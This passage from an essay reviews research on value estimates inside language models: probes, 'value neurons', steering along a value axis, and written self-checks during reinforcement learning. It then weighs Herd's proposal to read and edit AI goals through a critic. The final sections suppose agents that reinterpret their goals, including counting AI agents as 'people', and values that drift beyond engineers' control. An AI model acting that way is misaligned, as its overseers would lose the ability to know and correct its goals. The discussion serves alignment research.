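Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a small set of neurons carries the value estimate and another set carries its TD errors. They call these "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". A neuron here is one number in a layer's hidden state.

To find the value neurons, the researchers froze the language model and trained a two-layer probe on the hidden states of its answers. They trained the probe like an ordinary critic, by reducing its TD errors, with the correctness of the answer as the only reward and γ very close to 1. They then removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe predicted success about as well with 1% of its inputs as with all of them. They also found such small sets in instruction-tuned models not known for RLVR, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

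In this procedure, the researchers' probe learns from temporal-difference (TD) errors, using rewards and updates that the researchers supply. Such a probe could learn to predict success from any system whose internal states contain useful information, so the procedure does not show that the language model itself learns from TD errors.

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the units in one early layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Without this change, the model's accuracy was 75.2%.

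| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Units that help a probe predict the next token | Units chosen by Wanda, a pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero did little harm to factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8%.

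These units clearly matter for maths, but the fall in accuracy to 1.2% suggests much broader damage than the loss of a critic. A model that relied on an estimate of success while writing might give up too early or persist too long without it, but it should still be able to do the steps.

Intact factual recall doesn't rule that out, because recalling a fact takes only a few tokens. If the damage caused a fatal mistake on 0.3% of tokens, a five-token answer would be free of fatal mistakes in 98.5% of cases, but a 300-token solution in only about 41%.

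Xu and colleagues warn that some of the chosen units may simply have very large activations. A few such units can affect everything later layers do. They compared four other ways of choosing influential units in layer 2, and the most harmful of these reduced MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. They also leave open whether probes trained on different answers would select the same units.

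The predictions are modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, the average AUROC before the model answered was 0.67 for value neurons, 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for a version of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' method. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than value neurons on both benchmarks. The value-neuron scores also have an advantage, because they come from the best number of units for each case. AUROC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of the answer, but the probe can use the whole solution at that point.

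For the dopamine neurons, the researchers estimated the chance of success at each paragraph break by sampling several continuations. They trained another probe to predict the change from one break to the next, and kept only changes larger than 0.3. In one model, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.28 across all layers, and 0.15 when the researchers included changes as small as 0.1. Individual units that peak at key insights and dip at mistakes are clear examples, but the typical relationship is weak.

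The probe was still useful for search. At each paragraph break, a program generated four continuations and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models. The alternative with the highest average, which asked the model how likely each candidate was to be correct, reached 67.3%. The gap was smaller when the probe was compared with the best alternative for each model, at 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points.

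The same experiment also tested a score based on the policy identity. The identity suggests that when a policy is trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the change in a token's log-probability since before training should indicate the token's advantage. Selecting paragraphs by this score gave 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for selecting at random, so the idealized relationship was a poor guide to which step to take, at least in these models.

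### Changing the estimate while the model writes

In the search experiment, an added program chose between the continuations. To test whether the model's own choices depend on the estimate, researchers usually use steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states as the model writes and observing how the text changes.

Kirin tried to improve reasoning by steering along directions from probes, branching from altered states, and spending more loops on questions that a probe marked as hard. None of these methods produced better answers.

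Nwadike and colleagues looked more systematically, using a model with only 3 million parameters, small enough to test throughout. It learned to solve puzzles by combining numbers from a set of six to reach a target. For example, 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 can make 425, because 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. The model writes out its search and can mark when it returns to an earlier state. A program can check at every point whether the target is still reachable, so researchers don't have to rely on the final result.

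By the end of a solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. The team then steered the model with directions from three methods, at many positions and strengths. In the main tests on attention heads (the parts of the network that draw on earlier text), no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the best settings also made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong.

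This is good evidence against a direction that improves reasoning, but weaker evidence against an internal critic, because raising an estimate of success does not raise the chance of success. A critic whose estimate is too high should make the model persist with a bad approach, and one whose estimate is too low should make it abandon a good one. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how often the model backtracked and how long its solutions were, but not in a consistent pattern. The model had also learned by imitating search records, without rewards of its own.

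Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, measured effects closer to those a critic should have. They used a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 transcripts of this game and recorded the activity of Qwen3-8B as it processed them. In the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activity before the dash from the average activity after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

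The axis separated text before and after success with an AUROC above 0.95 on rules not used to construct it. It also applied to tasks unlike the game. On AIME problems, activity along the axis fell sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering upwards along the axis made such changes less common, and steering downwards made them more common. Upward steering also made the model more likely to answer that a partial solution would succeed. The effect reversed when the question was whether the solution would fail, so the steering was not simply making the model answer "yes".

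This is the best evidence that a language model uses something like an estimate of success, but it is incomplete. The axis may partly represent something else, such as having completed a requirement, which could also make a model stop checking and write less. In a test on code, the axis also gave lower scores to programs whose variables had been renamed to single letters, although renaming leaves a program correct. It separated these programs from the originals more clearly than it did programs with bugs. At least on code, then, it may respond to how normal the text looks.

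The other problem is that Jiang and colleagues set the strength of the steering relative to the overall size of the hidden states, so we can't tell whether the change was within the axis's natural range. This matters because, in the dopamine experiments, stimulation several times stronger than a natural reward had different effects from stimulation of normal strength.

Models also fail to use some of the information available inside them. Zhang and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning, which would otherwise have continued, once their probe estimated that a provisional answer was very likely correct. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. The model may still make some use of the estimate, because training without a penalty for length does little to encourage stopping early.

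The test of use therefore has a partial pass, from Qwen3-8B. A fuller one would keep the steering within the axis's normal range.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Most direct comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning did not create these estimates, because they are already present in the pretrained model and are not much weaker there.

Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons separately in the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B and in two models that other developers had made from it by RLVR. At the strictest threshold, which keeps 1% of units, the pretrained model shared about 44% of its value neurons with one trained model and 45% with the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The overlap was about the same for both even though the name of one, Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero, indicates that it was trained with PPO, which normally uses a critic. However, if the method mostly selects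 units with unusually large activations, the overlap might only show that fine-tuning leaves those units in place.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reaches a similar conclusion, that reinforcement learning draws on a representation of how well things are going that already exists in the pretrained model. The researchers trained language models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations, and extracted activation directions for rewarded and punished paths. Outside the maze, the punishment direction promoted words about failure and impossibility, and steering with it made models report that things were going badly.

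Pretraining could plausibly teach a language model to represent how likely an attempt is to succeed. A model can better predict what comes next in a student's worked solution if it detects that the student has gone wrong and may soon start again. The same kind of information would help it predict how arguments, games and bug reports end.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B over the course of reinforcement learning, as its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained a probe at each checkpoint to detect the error from a later step. For this type of error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a variation within the noise. A different probe could distinguish early from late checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final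 answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning.

This suggests that training improved the model's answers without improving its internal detection of errors. But the earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study could have missed an earlier change. Detecting a planted error is also a narrower task than estimating the chance of success.

Training can still change how a model uses what it represents. *Honesty Is a Race* found that reinforcement learning had driven some models to give the same verdict on every question. A fixed probe could still recover the internal information that the models' answers no longer expressed.

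Other kinds of training seem to have larger effects on the estimates themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes worked much better on a Llama model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions than on the ordinary instruction-tuned version. That fine-tuning was supervised, so the difference is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a critic. The preferred word had the highest score on the value axis in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. When told to use their preferred words as names in a program, the trained models wrote fewer comments, as they had under upward steering.

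Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than the desirability of an object, because the model did not choose an option in the user's message more often when they raised that option's score.

### Effects on learning

The estimate passes the test of learning only if it affects the training, as a critic's estimate does when the learner compares it with the outcome. An estimate that merely changes as a result of training does not pass.

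Ordinary GRPO does not use the model's internal prediction of success to calculate advantages. Suppose a model's internal activity indicates a 90% chance of solving the arithmetic problem used earlier, and two of its eight answers are correct. The advantage is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each incorrect one. These values would be the same if the activity had indicated a 10% chance. If a critic gave those estimates, the error for a correct answer would be +0.1 with the 90% estimate and +0.9 with the 10% estimate.

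The estimate could still affect training indirectly. If it makes the model change approach, it changes which answers the model produces and therefore which ones training can reinforce. But any activity that influences the text does the same, so this effect doesn't distinguish a critic from the rest of the policy.

Developers can add the missing connection between a model's internal predictions of success and its training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that trains a small estimator on the policy's hidden states during reinforcement learning and uses its prediction as the baseline. It needs no separate critic and no more than two answers to each prompt. Song and colleagues similarly trained a simple readout of their decision network. The policy's activity then helps determine the size and direction of each update, but only because the training program reads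 that activity and uses the result in the update.

In the brain, by contrast, the connection seems to be part of the circuit. The dopamine neurons that Campbell and colleagues studied produced TD errors from D1 activity without an experimenter calculating the errors.

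## Self-checking in written reasoning

Language models also evaluate their own progress in the text they write. After reinforcement learning, many check results, identify errors and return to earlier steps, so these written checks may also work like a critic.

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. A model might write:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53. **Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so I have counted it twice.** There are 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47.

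In the sentence in bold, the model judges its solution so far. Without that sentence, it would probably have given 53 as its final answer. Once the sentence is written, it is part of the state, and a correction becomes much more likely. A hidden-state probe, by contrast, reads an estimate that may never affect the text.

### Where the checks come from

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format, yet the model checked its work more often as training went on. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a set of ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *SRPO* (2025) describes similar growth in reflection in another training run. But R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, which would raise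 a simple count of such words. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, which may explain part of the spike.

GRPO can reinforce checking without rewarding it directly. In the earlier group of eight answers, two were correct. If four of the eight contain a check, including both correct ones, the average advantage is +0.58 for those four and −0.58 for the other four, so training makes checking more likely. A useless check in a correct answer gets the same +1.73 as a check that corrected a mistake.

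This works only if the model already writes some checks. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found a fair number of self-reflections in its answers, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found them in a small pretrained Qwen model too, though far less often than in a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that a model given its own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait," went on to write that it had probably made a mistake.

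Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. OLMo-3 7B used it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining. The rate rose to 4.0 after a later stage whose data included written reasoning, and to about 12.7 after reinforcement learning. In 17 of 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning to base models lacking the word, the models still hardly used it. Similar phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. Accuracy across the 18 runs still rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, so large gains in maths don't require this kind of written check.

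Some tasks may depend on checking more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Countdown, the kind of number puzzle that Nwadike and colleagues also studied. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. The Qwen model already checked its work and backtracked more often before this training.

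Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained these behaviors. Reinforcement learning afterward brought it up to Qwen's level, even if every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples filled with meaningless text of the same length left it at about 30–35%. Searching and checking therefore mattered more than correct examples or longer answers. These runs used PPO, so the unprepared Llama had a critic during training, but the critic did not make up for the missing behaviors.

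Counting particular words can also miss some checking. Late in training, the Qwen model stopped writing that a total was too high, for example, and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

### Training a model to check its work

Developers can also reward checking directly. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called RISE. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program scores them. The training program then puts some of these solutions into new prompts, and the model has to criticize each one and predict its score. A correct prediction earns a reward, and the solutions and critiques both contribute to the same PPO update.

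The table compares RISE with the same training without the checking task, averaged over five maths benchmarks. The last column shows the highest score a model could get by declaring all its own answers wrong.

| Model size | Problems solved: without RISE, with RISE | Correct verdicts: without RISE, with RISE | Declaring every answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0%, 24.4% | 26.8%, 74.5% | 75.6% |
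| 3 billion | 32.5%, 33.5% | 35.8%, 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7%, 42.9% | 46.6%, 69.2% | 57.1% |

The verdicts improved far more than the solutions. The models may have improved their verdicts partly by learning that most answers to hard problems are wrong, and the smallest model's average verdict accuracy is no better than if it had rejected every answer. But that model learned more than this on MATH500, where it solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its answers correctly.

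RISE also changed the checks inside ordinary solutions. One problem asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model without RISE accepted 222 after checking that it is divisible by 2 and 3, but overlooked that a multiple of 30 must end in 0. The RISE model checked both the last digit and the sum of the digits, and answered 2220. Among the largest model's solutions that contained words such as "verify", accuracy was 6.5 points higher with RISE.

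Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, trained a self-assessment that needs no written criticism. When an answer ends, the program reads the probability π(z) that the model gives to z, a token it otherwise never uses. The score is

r_s = β (log π(z) − c)

In their Qwen model, β is 0.1 and c is −23, the usual value of log π(z) before training. An extra term in the GRPO loss trains the score towards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even at a score of 1, log π(z) is −13, a probability of about two in a million, so the model almost never writes the token.

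Qwen2.5-7B's self-assessment score rose from 49.2 with ordinary GRPO to 79.6. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging correct answers and its accuracy in judging wrong ones, so a model that rejected every answer would score 0. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 80.0 on the same answers. Problem-solving accuracy rose only from 41.8% to 42.7%.

LaSeR comes closer to a critic than RISE does, because its score can also affect the size of an update:

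A = 0.9 A_checker + 0.1 A_self

LaSeR combines two GRPO advantages, one calculated from the answer checker's rewards and the other from the model's own scores. A higher self-score increases an answer's advantage, whereas a critic's higher estimate of success reduces the advantage of a correct answer. The self-score therefore works like a reward model's score, and it is available only once the answer is complete.

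The evidence that this feedback helps is weak. Including it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.4 and 0.1 points on two other models. On general questions, where the self-assessments were less accurate, the feedback made performance worse.

### Whether the checks change the answer

A useful check should respond to errors. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving models a correct partial solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. They recorded how often a word of revision appeared in the next two sentences. If H is the rate after an error and F is the rate after correct steps, then

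d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes errors better, and a lower c means that it raises the alarm more readily. For example, suppose training changes H from 50% to 90% and F from 10% to 40%. Then d′ rises from 1.28 to 1.53, and c falls from 0.64 to −0.51. Reinforcement learning changed OLMo-3 in both of these directions, so its checks carried more information about errors but also came more easily when nothing was wrong.

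Even a check that responds to errors may not correct them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every possible answer that eight reasoning models reached as they worked. They called the text between consecutive answers a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

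A check can be useful even if it usually confirms the first answer. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, a perfect check would confirm it 80% of the time. Kang and colleagues' method also doesn't count checks that catch a mistake before the model reaches any answer. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is difficult to explain if they check mainly when their chance of success is low.

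Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on solutions cut off after either the first answer or the sixth. With the same number of training tokens, the longer solutions improved final accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, with only 0.3 points from later corrections. Examples of reflection can therefore improve a model's reasoning without teaching it to correct mistakes.

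D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million solutions, mostly from small models they trained with GRPO. Only about 6% of the solutions contained a change of strategy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, 14% of solutions with such a change were correct, compared with 33% of the others. The gap shrank to about 8 points when they compared attempts at the same problem.

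A model that detects trouble should change strategy mainly when an attempt is already going badly, so the remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm. The choice of models may also explain why the changes are rare. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models seldom learn to use "wait" from reinforcement learning, whereas models fine-tuned on written reasoning use it often.

Clearer evidence comes from an intervention in which D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the same Qwen model to reconsider and try again. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong. The extra reasoning may have helped as much as the instruction to reconsider. The gain was larger when the model's token probabilities had shown more uncertainty, but the model's own changes of strategy did not reliably help in those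 cases. The token probabilities therefore indicated when a second attempt would help, but the model did not use this information well on its own.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of a single step by slightly changing the numbers in that step, making the model answer immediately, and recording how much the probability of its original final answer changes. The step's score is the average size of this change across two tests, one with the earlier steps intact and one with errors in them too. Suppose altering a check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they contain errors. Its score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The check was almost redundant in the original solution, but it could have helped if an earlier step had gone wrong.

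Many steps had almost no effect in either case. About 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's solutions to maths problems scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those in Qwen3.6-35B's. Some of these steps were self-checks. With Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues could also make a model use a correct check it had previously ignored by steering its hidden states.

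This method works better for testing calculations than decisions about what to do next. A sentence such as "this approach is not working" contains no numbers to alter. Its main effect may be on the next paragraph, but the model never writes that paragraph if it has to answer at once. So although the experiments show that many written checks are redundant, they could miss a few that matter a great deal.

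### How a written check differs from a critic

A written check and a critic can both evaluate a partial answer before anyone knows whether it will succeed, but they differ in most other respects.

| | PPO critic | Written check |
|---|---|---|
| When it gives a judgment | At every token | Only when the policy writes one |
| Form of the judgment | A number | Words, often just doubt or approval |
| Effect on the current answer | None | Becomes part of the text that guides later tokens |
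| Effect on learning | Helps set the advantage | Gets the same advantage as the rest of the answer under GRPO |

The policy chooses whether to write a check, just as it chooses whether to start a new calculation. A check therefore has its own value and advantage, which a critic could estimate. In RISE, for example, the PPO critic learns to predict the rewards of both solutions and criticisms.

A critic also gives an estimate when nothing seems wrong. Its estimate can fall from 0.8 to 0.6, although the policy might write nothing at either point. The fall could still lead to a written check. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, activity along the value axis dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait". If the axis represents expected success, the check would be a response to an estimate made elsewhere in the network.

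The largest difference is in learning. GRPO doesn't use a written verdict or the model's internal predictions of success when it calculates advantages. RISE trains the model on whether its verdict was right, but doesn't use the verdict as a baseline for the solution.

One reply is that people's deliberate judgments also differ from the proposed critic in the striatum. Someone adding up a bill may stop to check the total. Like a model's written check, this happens only occasionally and produces a verdict in words. On this view, a written check can be a real form of self-evaluation without resembling a dopamine signal. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro leave open whether reconsideration in models resembles people's sense of their own uncertainty or only sounds like it.

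The reply is a good reason to compare written checks with deliberate checking in people, but it doesn't make written checks evidence of a critic. A person could have both a critic and a separate system for deliberate checking, and the two could interact. For example, in the model of dopamine ramps with two sources of value, values inferred from a map of the world help train the stored values. A deliberate judgment might affect a person's later learning in a similar way, though no experiment described here tests this. Ordinary GRPO has no mechanism for written checks to affect learning in this way.

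## The proposal to find and edit goals in the critic

The internal estimates and written checks found in language models concern how well an attempt is going. A critic that stored what an agent wants would have a larger role. Seth Herd spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before turning to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), he argued that people's preferences are largely a critic's estimates of future reward. If engineers built an AI with a similar critic, they might be able to read and change its goals in one place.

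### Herd's argument

Herd begins with animal experiments in which dopamine behaves like a critic's error signal, and supposes that people make all their decisions with the same mechanism. If so, someone who values freedom has a critic that assigns a high value to the concept of freedom. The critic would also assign values to a programmer's subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program.

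The evidence for extending the theory this far is indirect. Herd cites brain scans of people receiving money and social rewards, and findings that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of early information about a water reward, even though the information couldn't change the reward. He acknowledges that no direct data show how the critic works in complex or abstract domains. The scans suggest that many kinds of reward reach one learning system, but a learner that stores no values would also need such a system.

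A critic that only trained the actor would give engineers no direct control over decisions. Herd therefore also claims that the critic takes part in planning, by estimating how good each imagined outcome would be. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, similarly looks ahead and compares the estimated values of the positions it could reach. In *Steering subsystems* (2023), Herd contrasts planning with habits, which a critic can train without taking part in the choice. His example is opening the fridge as he passes it, even when he isn't hungry.

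Suppose a planner gives a value of 0.6 to finishing a report and 0.5 to helping a colleague. If engineers raise the value of helping to 0.9, the planner switches to helping before it receives any new reward. Herd's last premise is that the critic also trains habits over time. Steps that lead towards helping now cause positive TD errors, so the actor gradually learns to take them without planning.

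To make the edit, engineers would prompt the system to think about something like human flourishing and, while the relevant concepts were active in the network, strengthen the connections from those concepts to the critic. Herd calls this a "set value to max" button, and he later endorsed a similar plan by Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AGI. Engineers would not have to teach the concept by rewarding examples of good behavior, because the system would already have learned what it means.

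### Choosing the target and keeping it in place

Herd says this would be far from a complete solution. Engineers would still have to find the right concepts, decide which goals they wanted, and deal with values that shift after the system is out of their control. He also thinks building such a goal-directed system is a terrible idea, though he expects people to do it anyway.

A simple critic shows why choosing the target is hard. Suppose it adds up the active concepts, each multiplied by a weight:

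V = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of concept i. The edit increases each weight in proportion to that concept's activity during the prompt. If "human flourishing" activates the concepts of people, pleasure and health equally, and each weight rises from 0 to 1, the value of flourishing becomes 3. But a plan to keep everyone drugged and happy also involves people and pleasure, so its value becomes 2. If the planner expects the first plan to work half the time and the second 90% of the time, their expected values are 1.5 and 1.8, and it chooses the drugs.

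Later learning can also undo the edit. Suppose engineers raise the value of an outcome to 10, but the system's reward for reaching it is only 2. With a step size of 0.1, each experience changes the value by

V ← V + 0.1(2 − V)

After 20 experiences, the value has fallen to about 3. Engineers could prevent this by changing the reward to match the edit, but then they would again have to specify rewards. They could also stop the critic from learning, but then it could not correct its mistakes.

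The discussion under Herd's post shows why that correction matters. One commenter asked how a critic that can value any idea would distinguish reality from imagination. If thinking about freedom produced a reward signal, a person could daydream instead of acting. Herd replied that someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be hungry in the evening, and the critic will learn from this failure. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on real rewards correcting the critic, and the same correction would gradually undo an edit that the rewards did not support.

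### The heroin objection

The commenter who raised the heroin objection, that a strong reward response is not yet a preference, also argued that their own reward circuitry, separated from the rest of their brain, would rate heroin highly. The circuitry would not contain the information that they don't value heroin, because that information is in the actor, which has learned from their experience.

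Herd replied that the critic is very much involved in the decision to avoid heroin, because it also evaluates the foreseen consequences. Suppose it gives +5 to the imagined high and −20 to the imagined addiction. Someone who thinks only about the high will be tempted, but someone who also foresees the addiction gets a total of −15 and stays away.

The two sides partly misunderstand each other because they use "critic" for both the innate reward system and the learned critic. The learned critic responds to the thought of heroin based on what the person has learned from related experiences, such as seeing an addict's misery or hearing a parent's disapproval. It can therefore give heroin a low value even if the person's innate reward system would respond strongly to the drug itself.

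Given this distinction, the objection is strong against any plan to read people's preferences from their innate rewards, but weaker against reading them from the learned critic. It still partly applies to the critic, because two people with identical critics could make different choices if only one of them thinks of the addiction. They would differ in their knowledge of the world, or in learned habits of thought that bring some consequences to mind and not others. Herd accepts that an adult's values can come from a complex interaction between the actor, the critic and a world model. An engineer who read only the critic could miss some of those values.

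Habits cause a similar problem. Herd agrees that the critic may play no part when people act out of habit, but he estimates that the critic governs the vast majority of mammalian behavior. The experiments on the tail of the striatum suggest that its influence is limited, because a teaching signal that ignores reward can strengthen a habit there. Such a habit might persist for a long time after the critic's values are changed.

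The example also shows how values can drift. If the person did try heroin, the innate response would train both the actor and the learned critic, and the person might come to want the drug. The commenter expected the new preference to be in the actor, while Herd expected it to be in both, with the critic probably changing faster. Neither offered evidence that would settle this. In either case, the innate rewards continue to shape the system's values after an engineer edits them.

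### Four conditions, applied to language models

For engineers to read and set a system's goals through its critic, the system has to meet four conditions:

- **Distinct readout:** an identifiable part of the system gives a value to the outcome under consideration.
- **Use during choice:** the system is more likely to pursue an outcome if this value is higher.
- **Influence on learning:** the value helps to train the system's habits.
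- **Editability:** engineers can change the value of a chosen outcome without damaging the rest of the system.

AlphaZero meets at least the first three conditions, because its explicit value estimates guide its search and the search results train its policy. The table applies the conditions to four things found in language-model training.

| | Distinct readout | Use during choice | Influence on learning | Editability |
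|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean in GRPO | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| PPO critic | Yes | Not normally | Yes | Partly, during training |
| Reward model | Yes, for finished answers | Not normally | Yes | Yes, but the policy then needs more training |
| Internal units that predict success | Partly | Partly | Not in ordinary GRPO | Partly |

The group mean is calculated after the answers are written, so it can't guide them, and it has no stored weights to edit. Overwriting the mean would not change the model's goals either. If a developer using Dr. GRPO replaced the mean of 0.25 in the earlier example with a fixed 0.9, the advantages would change from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.1 and −0.9. The updates would be noisier, but their average direction would stay the same, as with any fixed baseline.

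A PPO critic has weights and gives an estimate at every token, so a developer could try to edit it during training. Suppose the edit adds 0.5 to the estimate once a solution contains a check, and 20 tokens remain after the check. The TD error rises by 0.5 at the token that completes the check and falls by 0.5 at the end of the answer. The advantage of the completing token therefore changes by

0.5 × (1 − λ²⁰)

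The change is about +0.32 with λ at 0.95, so training would favour writing checks, but it is 0 with λ at 1. Even with λ at 0.95, the critic's own training would gradually remove the edit, since the check didn't earn the extra reward. After release, an edit would matter only if a search program used the critic.

The reward model is easier to change, because developers can train it on different human judgments. It corresponds to the innate reward system in the heroin example rather than to the learned critic. If developers train it to score honest answers higher, they still have to retrain the policy and hope that the policy learns honesty rather than something else that gets the same score. Herd wanted to edit the critic to avoid this guesswork.

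Internal units come closest to taking part in the model's choices, as steering Qwen3-8B suggested. But they may not form one general estimate, and steering them may also affect other functions. Ordinary GRPO also does not use them to calculate its updates.

Treating such units as a store of goals also risks mistaking ability for preference. Suppose a model solves 90% of arithmetic problems and 20% of geometry problems, and every correct answer earns a reward of 1. An accurate estimate of success is then 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.2 for geometry. The estimates differ only because the model is better at arithmetic. They don't show that it wants to do arithmetic, because the user chooses the problem.

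Estimates of whether an answer will be marked correct could work as preferences in an agent that chose its own problems by comparing those estimates. In a model that only answers the question it is given, raising the estimate for geometry problems is more likely to make the model overconfident about geometry. Such an estimate therefore isn't a record of the model's goals, even if the model uses it as it writes.

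### What remains for a model without a critic

In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), Herd extended his idea beyond critics to any method that lets a system learn many concepts first and then selects some of them as its goals. He compares this to teaching an alien what kindness means. Showing it examples of kind acts might work, but it could learn something subtly different. It would be safer to read the alien's mind and signal "that!" when it thought of kindness, or to use the word if the alien already knew some of the language.

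Editing a critic is one such method. Another, which Herd credits to John Wentworth, is to "retarget the search", which means finding a goal-directed search process inside a trained network, if one has developed, and pointing it at a different concept. This method needs no critic, but researchers must be able to find the search process. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that there is still no established way to attribute goals to such systems. The paper combines tests of behavior with analysis of internal representations in a language model that navigates a simple grid towards a target.

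One commenter questioned how much Herd's approach differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a pretrained model can already do, it also selects goals from what the model has learned. Some evidence supports this, since reinforcement learning usually increased written self-checks, such as "wait", only in models that already produced them. But developers who reward behavior do not see which internal concept they have selected.

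The simplest alternative is to write the main goal as a sentence in the prompt of a language-model agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act. People can read that sentence and change the agent's next plan by editing it. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that these agents are much safer because they store their goals in a form that people can read.

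However, a readable goal may not be the model's only goal. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* (Herd, 2025) lists other sources of goals, including the human texts used in pretraining, later fine-tuning, and conclusions the model reaches while reasoning. A goal's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. For example, an agent told to help people might come to believe that "people" includes AI agents like itself. A commenter added that looking for goals in a model's written reasoning often fails because the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down.

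Herd had hoped to keep the language model largely free of goals and let the surrounding program supply them. By September 2025, in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, he was more pessimistic, partly because developers were using reinforcement learning on long tasks to make the models more goal-directed. He also wrote that the brain mechanisms behind human values are "simply absent" in language models, whose apparent values are more like habits of thought. Without those mechanisms, he argued, a model is freer than a person to reinterpret its goals through reasoning.

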